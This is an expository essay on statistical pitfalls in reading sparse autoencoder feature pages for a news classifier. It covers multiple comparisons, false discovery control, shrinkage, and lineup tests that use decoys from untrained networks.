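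Asking a colleague for a second opinion may not help much if the analyst chooses what to show. Xiong, van Weelden and Franconeri (2020), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Visual Data Communication*, told people a story about political events, then showed them a graph of polling data in which the story made one pattern stand out. People expected viewers who had not heard the story to notice the same pattern, even though they were told to ignore what they knew. Once the analyst has decided that the snippets are about lawsuits, she may find it hard to believe that anyone could read them differently, and so not ask.

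These experiments used charts, so we can't infer from them how large the effect of a feature label is. The studies of SAE features above didn't compare people who had read a label with people who had not. Early trials with a language model by Tian and colleagues provide one hint. When they gave the model that wrote new passages an automatically generated label as well as the examples, fewer of its passages activated the feature than when it had only the examples. They attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

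### Four changes to the page

The easiest change is to replace some of the top examples with passages from every level of activation. Twenty mixed passages take no longer to read than twenty top ones, and they would have shown the analyst at once that the lawsuit label was too narrow. The software should rank all activating passages by activation, split them into groups of equal size, such as tenths, and take the same number from each group. If it divides the activation scale into equal ranges instead, the few strong activations will be overrepresented, and the share of passages that fit the label will no longer estimate its precision. However, Paulo and colleagues found that mixed examples sometimes led the language model to write labels so broad that they meant little, and a tired person might do the same.

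Mixed examples can't reveal low sensitivity, because all of them activate the feature. Near misses can. These are passages that fit the label or closely resemble the examples but may leave the feature inactive. "Coffin" was a near miss for coffee, but it did activate the feature. The analyst can type a few near misses into the test box, and software could search a corpus for others. Passages with low activation are not a good substitute. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tested different kinds of explanation for features of image models by having GPT-5.6 predict which of two images had the higher activation. Top examples worked better than text labels in every setting, even though the same model had written the labels. Adding images with low activation could not directly separate properties that occur together. If every top image has a red bird on a branch, a picture of a bus doesn't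 help the analyst tell whether the feature responds to the bird or the branch, but a picture of a red bird on water would. Adding images that showed the effect of changing the feature improved accuracy in seven of eight settings, so intervening on a feature can help to show what it means.

Showing the full context corrects a different error, which participants in Kerrigan and colleagues' study complained about. Whole articles would make every page slow to read, so a feature browser could instead lengthen each snippet until it reproduced most of the original activation, and mark the features that needed long passages. A label written from 20 or 30 tokens deserves the least trust for those features.

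Hiding the label until the analyst has typed a guess would add perhaps half a minute per feature. If her guess and the label disagree, she knows the page needs a closer look. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because she and the labeling model may have read the same unrepresentative snippets, so hiding the label works best with mixed examples. An analyst who reads 30 pages in half an hour won't do all of this for each one. She doesn't need to for features she is about to discard, but she does need precision and sensitivity for the few that her explanation of the misfiled stories depends on.

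## False discoveries from looking at many features

An analyst can describe a feature accurately and still draw a false conclusion from it because of how she found it. Suppose she ranks all 6,144 features of the news classifier by error rate and opens the top one. It responds to lawsuits against companies, and the classifier misfiled 7 of the 20 articles that activate it. With thousands of features in the ranking, this one may have come first by chance.

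Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem: the more patterns someone examines, the higher the chance of at least one false finding. A conventional statistical test has a 5 percent chance of reporting a pattern in data that contain none. For ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

For 20 tests it is 64 percent.

Most analysts care about what share of their findings are false. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with 100 possible correlations, of which 10 are real. A test that detects 80 percent of real correlations will find 8 of them, but it will also report 5 percent of the other 90, which is 4 or 5. More than a third of the reported correlations are therefore false, even though each test had only a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. This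 share is called the false discovery rate.

### A ranking with nothing to find

Suppose the news classifier misfiles 8 percent of articles, each feature is active on 20 articles, and no feature has anything to do with the errors. The average feature will have 1.6 misfiled articles. The chance that a given feature has five or more is

1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.08ᵏ × 0.92²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.018

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 4 and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k articles out of 20. Multiplying by 6,144 gives about 113 features.

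| Misfiled articles out of 20 | Error rate | Features expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 25% or more | 113 |
| 6 or more | 30% or more | 23 |
| 7 or more | 35% or more | 4 |
| 8 or more | 40% or more | 0.5 |

An analyst who reads the top 30 pages of this ranking will see only features with at least three times the average error rate, and all of them are there by chance. Many will have clear themes, because they are ordinary features. She could easily think of a reason why lawsuits or gadgets would confuse a news classifier.

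The expected number of false discoveries is the same whether or not the features are related, but related features tend to produce them together. If a few misfiled stories happen to activate 15 features for company names, all 15 rise in the ranking and look like separate pieces of evidence, even though they come from the same few stories. Larger collections also contain rarer coincidences. A one-in-a-million coincidence should turn up about 50 times among the 50 million features and other directions on Neuronpedia.

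Tools that recommend charts have the same problem. In *Towards Sustainable Insights*, Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues collected 104 sets of answers to dozens of mostly unrelated survey questions. Their version of SeeDB's method, which recommends charts that differ strongly from the one on screen, generated about 2.1 million candidate charts and recommended 708,109 of them. In the same data, people who had been to a sauna were more likely to know that the database researcher Mike Stonebraker is not a character in "The Simpsons". This correlation passed a standard test with a p-value of 0.036, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur 3.6% of the time if there were no real pattern. A feature ranking also scores every feature and shows the most extreme ones first. A user who tests only the top feature can't correct for this search unless she knows how many features the software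 scored.

### When a glance counts as a test

People who browse charts or feature pages often run no statistical tests, but they can still make false discoveries. Zgraggen gives the example of an invented charity worker, Jean, who looks at ten yearly charts of how many new donors gave again. Nine look much alike, but the tenth shows noticeably more donors returning in the year the charity sent out USB drives, so Jean wants to send them again. But the data are random, and Jean found the difference by comparing ten charts with his idea of something interesting and keeping the one that matched. Testing that year alone gives a p-value of 0.028, while correcting for all ten comparisons raises it to 0.306.

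Zhao and colleagues count a chart as a test only when the user draws a conclusion from it or uses it to decide what to look at next. Software can't observe this, so their tool, AWARE, assumes that a chart of the whole dataset is not a test and that any filtered chart tests whether the filter makes a difference. The user can correct these assumptions. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, a user who opens a feature's page to see what is there has not run a test, but one who sorts by error rate and notices that the top rows are about companies has.

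Pu and Kay, in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, mention a critique by Jessica Hullman and Jeffrey Heer that this view of exploration is too narrow, since an analyst may simply be getting familiar with the data. Pu and Kay also exempt tasks in which nobody generalizes, such as searching listings for a house. Some feature browsing is similar. Someone who wants to make a model sarcastic needs a feature that does so reliably, and it doesn't matter if that feature was the 200th she tried. The analyst with the misfiled stories does need to generalize, because she has the whole dictionary of features but only a sample of articles, and she wants to know how the classifier treats articles in general.

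### Twenty-eight students and 155 insights

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues ran the main experiment on this problem, reported in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (2018). They gave artificial data about either shoppers or sleepers, with 300 or 1,000 records, to 28 university students who had taken at least introductory statistics. The software had paired the attributes at random and made each pair correlated, so the researchers knew which relationships were real. The students explored the data for up to 15 minutes with a tool for making and filtering charts, and wrote down "any reliable observations".

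They reported 155 insights. The published averages correspond to these totals:

| Type of claim | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| There is a pattern | 28 | 91 |
| There is no pattern | 35 | 1 |

The average student was right 37.5 percent of the time, and the average false discovery rate was 73.8 percent. Later papers usually quote the statement in the study's abstract that "over 60%" of insights were false. That figure is the share of all insights that were wrong, including claims that there was no pattern. It is 62.5 percent when averaged by student and 59 percent across all 155 insights. Some later papers call it the false discovery rate, which makes the students' positive claims look more reliable than they were.

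The false discovery rate depends heavily on how many real patterns there are to find. The shopping data had 12 attributes, which form 66 pairs, and only 6 of those pairs were correlated. A student who picked pairs at random and called them related would have been wrong 91 percent of the time. The students did better, but their rate of 73.8 percent probably won't hold for other data. In a feature browser the rate may be higher, since only a few of 6,144 features may relate to a particular kind of error.

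The researchers then compared three ways of testing the insights statistically. The first used the data the student had already seen and corrected for the number of insights reported. The second used new data from the same source. The third used the original data again but corrected for every comparison the student had made, reported or not. To count these comparisons, a researcher sat with each student to watch a recording of their session, with their eye movements drawn on the screen, and asked about every step. The researchers found 620 unreported comparisons, four for each reported insight. A typical student made about 28 comparisons in 15 minutes and reported five or six.

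Testing on the same data cut the average false discovery rate from 73.8 to 11.0 percent, still about twice the 5 percent the correction is meant to guarantee. The other two methods brought it close to that target, at 4.6 and 6.2 percent. An analyst who can't get new data can therefore do about as well by correcting for everything she looked at, but this requires reviewing the recordings, which few analysts would do.

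Most of the improvement came from running tests at all. Counting the unreported comparisons, or using new data, removed only another five or six percentage points. This suggests that the students mainly mistook ordinary noise for patterns, in charts that didn't show how much noise to expect. The study had no group that looked at only one or two charts, so it can't show how much of the 73.8 percent came from looking at many. It also can't show whether experts would do better or worse. Students who rated their statistical background higher were no more accurate, but with 28 people only a strong relationship would have been visible.

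### Focused questions and visible uncertainty

People make far fewer mistakes when they have a specific question. In *Characterizing Exploratory Visual Analysis*, Battle and Heer (2019) studied 27 users of the charting program Tableau working with three datasets. At most 25 percent of their answers were wrong on focused questions, such as which of four aircraft parts appeared to get damaged the most. Battle and Heer described the participants as cautious analysts.

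That figure is an error rate for all answers, so it should be compared with the students' 62.5 percent. The tasks were also different. Battle and Heer suggested that their participants knew more about data and that focused tasks made them more careful. A question about which part appears most damaged can also be answered from the dataset alone, whether or not the same part would come first in next year's records. Similarly, an analyst can correctly identify which of four features is active on the most misfiled stories in her data, but she may be wrong if she treats that answer as a general fact about the classifier.

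In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) criticized the earlier work for leaving out two things analysts normally have: a display of uncertainty and a reason to be careful. They recruited 180 people online and showed them 12, 16 or 20 charts at once. Each chart showed the profits of 20 of the 200 stores in a region. Participants judged whether each region's average profit was above zero. They won 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable and lost 150 for doing so incorrectly, and high scores earned a cash bonus. This scoring encouraged them to keep the false discovery rate at 25 percent.

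One group saw the 20 stores as dots, another saw the average with a bar for its 50 percent confidence interval, and the third saw a curve showing how plausible each value of the average was. Sarma and colleagues compared the groups with two automatic strategies. One tested each region without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the other used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction.

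| Who decided | False discovery rate |
|---|---|
| People who saw dots | Higher than with uncorrected tests |
| Uncorrected tests | 43–46% |
| People who saw intervals | 39% |
| People who saw curves | 34% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 5–17% |

Displays of uncertainty clearly helped. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people who saw them were probably making some imperfect correction for multiple comparisons, but general caution would explain the results at least as well. Someone who corrects for the number of charts should become stricter as that number grows, yet the share of charts that participants wrongly marked as profitable was no lower with 20 charts than with 12. Only two of the 180 participants reported adjusting for the number of charts, one by mentally adding 50 percent to the length of every bar. More people became stricter after losing points. Someone using a feature browser gets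 no such feedback after drawing a wrong conclusion about a feature.

Adding intervals to a feature ranking would therefore help, but it would not be enough. For a feature with 5 misfiled articles out of 20, a 95 percent interval for the error rate runs from about 9 to 49 percent. The analyst can see from this range that the 25 percent is imprecise. But the interval just excludes the classifier's average of 8 percent, so she might still conclude that the feature is unusual. In the ranking with nothing to find, the intervals for all 113 lucky features would also exclude the average.

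### Controlling the share of false findings

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure takes a list of m p-values and a target false discovery rate α. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × α

It then counts the first k results as discoveries. For example, suppose the analyst chose ten features before looking at their error rates, then tested whether each feature's articles are misfiled unusually often. Her target is 5 percent.

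| Rank | p-value | Threshold (rank/10 × 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.120 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.270 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.050 |

The last p-value at or below its threshold is the fourth, so the first four features count as discoveries. The third counts even though its p-value is above its own threshold. Without correction, she would have accepted six. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false discovery by comparing every p-value with 0.05/10, would have left her with two.

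In this calculation, m must be the number of features she considered. If these were the top ten in a ranking of all 6,144, the first threshold would be 0.05/6,144, or about 0.000008, and none of them would qualify. With 20 articles per feature, a feature would need at least 10 misfiled articles to get under that threshold. A feature with a true error rate of 25 percent has about a 1.4 percent chance of reaching 10, so the correction would remove nearly all the real findings along with the false ones.

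Knowledge of the subject can reduce the loss. Savvides, Henelius and colleagues (2019), in *Significance of Patterns in Data Visualisations*, note that experts ask fewer irrelevant questions and so need a weaker correction. If the analyst considers only the 40 features whose labels mention companies, the strictest threshold is 0.05/40, and 7 misfiled articles are enough to meet it. A feature with a true rate of 25 percent now has a 21 percent chance of passing. She must choose the 40 without looking at their error rates, because otherwise she is still searching the whole list.

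#### Corrections for someone who is still browsing

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, but someone browsing doesn't know how many features she will examine. If she reapplied it after each new feature, an earlier discovery might no longer count as one. Zhao and colleagues avoid this with alpha-investing, a method from earlier statistical work that gives the analyst a budget. With a 5 percent target, she typically starts with 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Before each test she sets a threshold αⱼ. If the p-value is at or below αⱼ, she has a discovery and the budget grows by up to 0.05. Otherwise, the budget shrinks by αⱼ / (1 − αⱼ). When it runs out, she has to stop testing.

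Under one simple rule, each failure uses up a tenth of the starting budget, which means a stake of about 0.0047 per test. Ten failures in a row would exhaust her budget, while each discovery adds enough for about ten more failures. Zhao and colleagues also propose smaller stakes for tests that use less data. One version multiplies the stake by the square root of the share of records involved, so a feature active on 20 of 2,000 articles would get a tenth of the usual stake.

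The budget controls the marginal false discovery rate, which is the expected number of false discoveries divided by the sum of the expected number of all discoveries and a constant, usually 0.95 here. Later tests never change earlier decisions, which suits browsing, but the order of the tests matters. An analyst who starts with her worst guesses may have no budget left to test her best one. Zhao and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell a user to stop exploring. Their analysis also assumes that the tests are independent, but tests of features that are active on the same articles are dependent.

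They prove that the guarantee still holds for a selection of discoveries, such as those the analyst wants to publish, if she picks them without regard to their p-values. The proof assumes that each discovery is equally likely to be false. That assumption is doubtful for someone looking for surprising features, since surprising findings are more often wrong.

Savvides and colleagues handle related patterns better. They separate the patterns visible in one view from the series of views that the analyst opens, a distinction they also draw in *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2023). Within a view, their software generates many artificial datasets that follow the analyst's current assumptions and finds the smallest p-value in each. The adjusted p-value of a real pattern is the share of artificial datasets whose smallest p-value is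 at least as low as the pattern's own. The method resembles the lineup, in which a person tries to pick the real chart out of a set of fakes, but here software makes the comparison. If 15 features are active on almost the same articles, they also rise and fall together in the artificial datasets, so the correction treats them as little more than one feature.

To correct across views, the software multiplies the adjusted p-values by 2 in the first view, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on. The analyst can open as many views as she likes without exceeding the overall limit on false findings. But a pattern with an adjusted p-value of 0.001 within its view ends up at 0.002 in the first view and at 1 in the tenth. If each ranking in a feature browser counted as a view, she would have to start with the most promising ranking.

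The method also lets her add what she has learned to her assumptions. In a sample of 90 people from US census data, marriage was strongly associated with high income, with an adjusted p-value of 0.001. With that relationship included in the assumptions, neither sex nor education was significant. The analyst could do the same with article length, which might explain why a whole group of features has a high error rate.

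### Shrinking the scores

A correction answers a yes-or-no question, but a ranking needs a good estimate for every feature. Pu and Kay argue that regularization suits this purpose better. In its simplest form, it pulls each estimate toward the overall average, and it pulls harder when there are fewer data. Statisticians also call this shrinkage. For error rates, the browser could use

shrunk rate = (misfiled articles + 0.08 × s) / (all articles + s)

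where s sets the strength of the pull. With s = 100, each feature starts as if it had already been active on 100 articles with the average error rate.

| Feature | Raw error rate | Shrunk error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 articles misfiled | 25% | 10.8% |
| 60 of 400 articles misfiled | 15% | 13.6% |

The two features change places, as they should, because chance could easily produce the first result but would very rarely produce the second. The software can estimate s from the data. If error rates differ between features no more than chance would explain, s should be very large, and every feature will end up near 8 percent. The analyst would then see an almost flat ranking instead of 113 apparent discoveries.

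Shrinkage can also hide real problems. A rare feature with a true error rate of 25 percent also drops to around 10.8 percent, and an analyst who reads 30 pages will never reach it. Pu and Kay knew of no visual analytics tool that used the method, and their paper is a proposal without a user study. They suggest either showing the corrected estimate beside the raw data or changing the displayed data directly. In a feature browser, showing both rates would let the analyst see when a high score is based on a few articles.

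### What fresh text can settle

New data are often expensive in medicine or business, so analysts there may have to split the data they have. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a test on 500 records from each of two groups detects a real difference 99 percent of the time. If the analyst splits the records in half and requires the difference to show up in both halves, the detection rate falls to about 76 percent. Someone studying a language model can avoid this loss by running the model on more text.

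The analyst could take the 113 lucky features and collect 100 new articles that activate each one. On average, each feature would then have about 8 misfiled articles instead of the 25 or more that its original error rate predicts. A given lucky feature has about a 0.09 percent chance of reaching 18 misfiled articles, so the chance that any of the 113 does is about one in ten. A feature with a true error rate of 25 percent would reach 18 about 96 percent of the time. This check is much better than a strict correction on the original 20 articles, though it can't recover real features that the first test missed. About four in ten features with a true error rate of 25 percent would have had fewer than five misfiled articles in that test.

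She still has to count how many features she checks. If she tests all 113 on only 20 new articles each, about two would again have five or more misfiled articles by luck. She needs only new text to find out whether a feature is active on lawsuits, but to measure error rates she needs articles already labeled with the correct category, and for rare features she may have to search a great many of them.

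Testing on fresh text removes features that stood out by chance, but the analyst is still free to decide what a result means. Pu and Kay call the wider problem forking paths, after an essay by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, and define it as "unaddressed flexibility in data analysis that leads to unreliable conclusions". An analyst who runs only one test can still have this problem if she would have run a different test had the data looked different. SAEfarer offers four news categories and two wildcards for both the predicted and the true category, so there are up to 36 rankings, although some would make no sense. She can also choose another layer, ignore weak activations, or set a feature aside as polysemantic, and none of these choices feels like a test while she is making it.

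The label is the most flexible part. Suppose 25 of the first 100 new articles that activate the "Google" feature are misfiled, and 250 of the first 1,000. She can now be confident that articles activating this feature are misfiled unusually often. But the reason could be that they are about technology companies, American companies, lawsuits or share prices, and another 10,000 articles of the same kind would fit all four explanations equally well.

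To choose between her explanations, she needs articles for which they predict different results, such as stories about a technology company's new office or a lawsuit against a hospital. She should write down each explanation's predictions before she runs the classifier on these articles, because if she rewords a label afterwards, she will need fresh articles to test it.

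## Comparing a pattern with what chance would produce

Corrections for multiple comparisons start from a p-value, which an analyst reading a feature page usually doesn't have. She sees two humps in a histogram or a theme in a column of snippets, and no standard formula gives the probability of seeing such a pattern by chance. But software can generate many versions of the same display under a null assumption, such as "these two variables are unrelated". Together, these versions show the reference distribution, and she can compare the real display with them.

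### Lineups and Rorschachs

*Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) turned this comparison into a formal test called the lineup, after the police procedure.

1. The software makes 19 charts under the null assumption. To test whether housing costs are related to climate across US cities, it shuffles the housing costs among the cities. This breaks any link between the two variables but leaves the values of each unchanged.
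2. It hides the real chart at a random position among the 19.
3. Someone who has not seen the real chart picks the one that looks most different.

If the null assumption is true, the real chart is the same kind of chart as the other 19, and the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. A correct pick therefore has a p-value of 0.05. Nobody has to specify the pattern in advance, because the 1 in 20 chance is the same whether a slope, a curve or a cluster makes the real chart stand out. An analyst can be her own viewer if the software hides the real chart's position from her, but only once, because afterwards she would recognize the chart.

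More viewers give a smaller p-value. If K viewers choose independently, the chance that x or more of them pick the real chart by luck is

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(K, i) × (1/20)ⁱ × (19/20)ᴷ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs from i = x to K. For three of five viewers, the terms are 0.00113, 0.00003 and a negligible third, which add up to about 0.0012.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that viewers choose independently. If all five viewers have exactly the same taste, they will all pick the same chart, and the chance that it is the real one is still 1 in 20. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2014) gives an example in which 72 people saw the result of the 2012 US presidential election among 19 results simulated from the polls, and 12 picked the real one. The formula above gives a p-value of about 0.0002, but Majumder and colleagues reported 0.0077 after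 adjusting for everyone having seen the same charts. VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues later proposed a calculation that allows for some null charts being more eye-catching than others, in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*.

Lineups can overturn a finding that looks convincing. *Data Visualization*, a set of lecture slides (Cook, 2015), describes 48 wasps of four types with measurements of 40 genes. The two-dimensional view that best separated the types showed clear groups. When researchers shuffled the type labels and found the best view again, the groups looked just as clear. With so few wasps and so many measurements, some view will separate almost any four groups. An analyst who colors a feature map by category and adjusts the view until the colors separate could also mistake a chance pattern for a real one.

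Buja and colleagues also proposed the Rorschach, named after the inkblot test, in which all the charts come from the null assumption. It measures how often a person reports a pattern when there is none. The viewer shouldn't know that every chart is null, so the software may include the real chart with some known probability. In a feature browser, an analyst could label 20 pages before starting work, most of them from random directions. If she confidently labels 14 of the random ones, she knows that her sense of a clear theme is poor evidence.

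### Lineups against standard tests

An earlier paper by the same team, *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (2013), compared lineups with standard tests on simulated regression data. Online participants answered questions such as which scatterplot had the steepest slope. The lineups did about as well as the standard tests. They were more likely to detect large effects, and they did better on contaminated data, which break the tests' assumptions.

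These lineups had an advantage because their questions named the pattern to look for, whereas viewers are ordinarily told only to find the odd one out. Majumder and colleagues later examined ten lineup experiments and found that viewers' skill varied substantially. Practice made viewers faster but no more accurate, so using several viewers probably helps more than training one.

Where a standard test exists, it is much quicker than a lineup, but with enough data it will also find differences that don't matter. Cook describes a study of nearly half a million flights at Seattle's airport, in which tests found statistically significant differences in efficiency for almost every wind direction. An analyst who runs a model on a million documents will have the same problem, and a lineup at least shows her whether a difference is large enough to see.

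### Spikes and gaps in a histogram

People can pick out the real chart only if the type of chart makes the pattern visible. Correll, Li and colleagues used lineups to measure this in *Looks Good To Me*. In each lineup, nineteen charts each showed 50 random values from a bell curve. The twentieth had a flaw: a spike of identical values, a gap where values were missing, or a clump of outliers. They analyzed the answers of 30 people, who each saw 81 lineups and knew which type of flaw to look for.

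In one lineup, 10 of the 50 values were identical, forming a spike. Only 35 percent of participants found the spike when the charts were density plots (smooth curves) with heavy smoothing. 85 percent found it when each value was a faint dot, so that the repeated values made one dark dot. Gaps were hardest to find in histograms. Accuracy was 7 percent with 7 bars, the number a common default rule recommends for 50 values, barely above the 5 percent expected from guessing. With 14 bars, it was 36 percent.

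Participants were most accurate overall with density plots, at 57 percent, compared with 48 percent for dots and 41 percent for histograms, but no type of chart was best for everything. Heavy smoothing hid spikes but made outliers easier to see. Participants had an easier task than most analysts, who see one chart at a time and don't know what might be wrong with it.

Feature pages rely on histograms, so both flaws could affect what an analyst concludes. Suppose a feature is active on 190 tokens, 40 of which come from one legal notice that appears in 40 documents. The activation is the same each time because the surrounding text is the same. The same default rule gives 9 bars for 190 values, which hides the 40 copies in one tall bar, and the analyst would take them for 40 separate pieces of evidence. Wide bars would also hide a gap between weak and strong activations, which might mean that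 the feature responds to two different things. A row of faint dots under the histogram would show both the repeated values and the gap while taking up little space.

### Looking as a form of model checking

Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, argue that people compare a chart with a reference even when nobody has drawn one. A pattern surprises viewers only when it differs from what they expected. Someone who calls a histogram lopsided is comparing it with a symmetrical curve that isn't on the screen. On this view, every exploratory chart is a check of some model, usually an unstated one, and exploratory and confirmatory analysis are much closer than Tukey suggested by comparing them to detective work and a trial. Gelman later titled a blog post *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis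 are the same thing* (2025).

They advise designers to make the model explicit by letting users specify a reference distribution and displaying it with the data. A feature browser could draw a gray outline behind each histogram to show the typical shape for features that are active equally often.

Some of the evidence they cite comes from experiments by Nguyen and colleagues on default displays. Compared with people who saw only averages, people who saw individual records were less than a fifth as likely to report an effect without mentioning its size. They were also more sensitive to whether the chart showed 50 records or 1,000. These results are a good reason to display variation, but they don't show that people check data against a mental model.

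The statistician Susan VanderPlas makes a similar objection in *Designing Graphics Requires Useful Experimental Testing Frameworks* (2021), calling the proposal one more conceptual framework that is "difficult to test or falsify as presented". A supporter can say that any pattern an analyst reports departed from her implicit model, and that any pattern she ignores was one the model predicted. Hullman and Gelman anticipate this objection, arguing that a theory needn't be completely accurate to be useful, as long as it leads to testable predictions. Their idea would become testable if researchers measured the model first, for example by asking analysts to sketch the histogram they expect and then checking whether they comment on departures from their sketch.

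Other work raises doubts about how well people check patterns by eye. In the experiments in *Beware of Validation by Eye* (2024), participants were better at fitting a line to a scatterplot by eye than at judging whether a line already drawn was a good fit. An analyst may therefore do better if she writes down her own estimate before the browser shows her the reference. In *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, Long and Kay (2024) criticize the use of lineups to compare chart designs. They reanalyzed an earlier study of color scales with signal detection theory, which separates a viewer's ability to distinguish a pattern from noise from their readiness to report one. Their results agreed with the original study's, so the simpler scoring had not been misleading in that case.

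### Choosing the null for a feature

A lineup tests only the assumption used to make the other charts. Wickham, Cook and colleagues hid a real map of cancer deaths among maps simulated as if deaths in neighboring places were unrelated. Someone who picks out the real map has shown only that neighboring places have related death rates. People in neighboring places tend to have similar ages and incomes, so almost any real health map would stand out.

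Feature browsers have the same problem with weak nulls. The simplest null shuffles a feature's activations across tokens, which turns its top examples into random snippets. Almost any direction looks meaningful compared with those. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the neurons' top sentences looked much more meaningful than random sentences, but no more meaningful than the top sentences for random directions.

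Random directions have a value on every token, so they need adjusting before they can serve as decoys for an SAE feature. The software can set a threshold for each direction so that it is active on the same share of tokens as the feature. Otherwise the viewer may notice only that one panel shows something that is rarely active.

| Decoys | If the real feature stands out | What could still be wrong |
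|---|---|---|
| The feature's own activations, shuffled | Its activity depends on the text | It may respond only to one common word |
| Random directions with the same firing rate | Its pattern is clearer than a random direction's | An untrained network might produce the same pattern |
| Other features with the same firing rate | It is unusual for a feature | It may be unusual for a trivial reason |
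| Features of an SAE trained on a random network | Training the model contributed to the pattern | The label may be wrong, or the feature may not affect the output |

The decoys must also go through the same search as the real feature. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the top feature in her error ranking, with 7 of 20 articles misfiled, is linked to errors. If the software shuffles which articles count as misfiled and shows her the same feature again, the feature will usually have only one or two misfiled articles, and the real chart will look remarkable. Instead, the software should rank all 6,144 features again after each shuffle and show the top one. In the ranking with nothing to find, about 98 percent of these top features would have at least 7 misfiled articles if the features were independent, so hers would look ordinary.

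### Features from untrained networks

Researchers used untrained networks as a null before SAEs became popular. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Some methods produced very similar maps both times, so those maps could not explain what the classifier had learned.

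Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labeled 100 features from each SAE, and they scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a model judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise instead of a consistent vector for each token, and the scores fell almost to chance.

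The control helps explain the result. Even in a random network, the word "lawsuit" always enters as the same vector, and layers of random weights may preserve much of this structure. An SAE can then find a feature for "lawsuit" that is easy to label, even though the network has learned nothing about lawsuits. In small artificial examples, Heap and colleagues found some support both for the idea that random networks preserve this structure and for the idea that they add such structure themselves, but did not settle which matters more. The control is also a weak null. If they had compared the random networks only with the noise, they would have found the features of untrained networks highly meaningful.

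One measure did separate trained from random networks. For each feature, let pₜ be the share of its total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature active on a single word has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there respond to more abstract properties. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise this way. Entropy takes little compute and would be useful to add to a feature page, though it doesn't measure abstraction directly, since a feature spread evenly over eight unrelated words also has an entropy of 3.

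Earlier results were more favorable to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. Other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Useful chess concepts don't match single input tokens as neatly as many language concepts do, so a random network has less meaningful structure to pass on from its input.

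In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, but randomized parts of the SAE. In their "soft-frozen" version, each feature's decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting direction. These features scored 0.88 on a test of automatic labels, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores don't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

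The conclusion is sound, but the soft-frozen features are less random than they seem. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance. Training could also change the encoder, which determines what text activates each feature. When the researchers kept the encoder random, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7. This version scored 0.63 on a test of editing facts by changing features, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 for an ordinary SAE and up to 0.78 for the soft-frozen one.

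Neither paper matched individual features on firing rate. Both fixed or closely controlled the average number of active features per token, but a trained SAE could still have more very rare features than a random one, and rare features may be easier to label. Both papers criticize the scores, but neither claims that SAEs learn nothing.

### A lineup for a feature page

Suppose the analyst has described a feature as responding to some legal disputes involving companies, and wants to know whether this theme reflects something the classifier learned or is no clearer than the themes an untrained network would produce. The best decoys for this test are features from an SAE trained on a copy of the classifier with random weights. The browser's developers would have to train this SAE only once, and could then use its features as decoys for every page.

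1. The software picks nine decoys with about the same firing rate as the real feature.
2. It makes ten panels in random order, each with six passages drawn from all levels of activation. The passages have the same length, and the active token is marked. The panels have no labels, scores or promoted tokens.
3. A colleague who has not seen the feature picks the panel whose passages have the clearest shared meaning beyond a repeated word, and writes that meaning down.
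4. Four more colleagues do the same, each with nine new decoys.

The question is narrower than Majumder and colleagues recommend because asking which panel looks "most different" might let an incoherent feature pass the test. Many decoys will probably have one word marked in every passage, so the real feature might stand out from these tidy panels only because it was incoherent.

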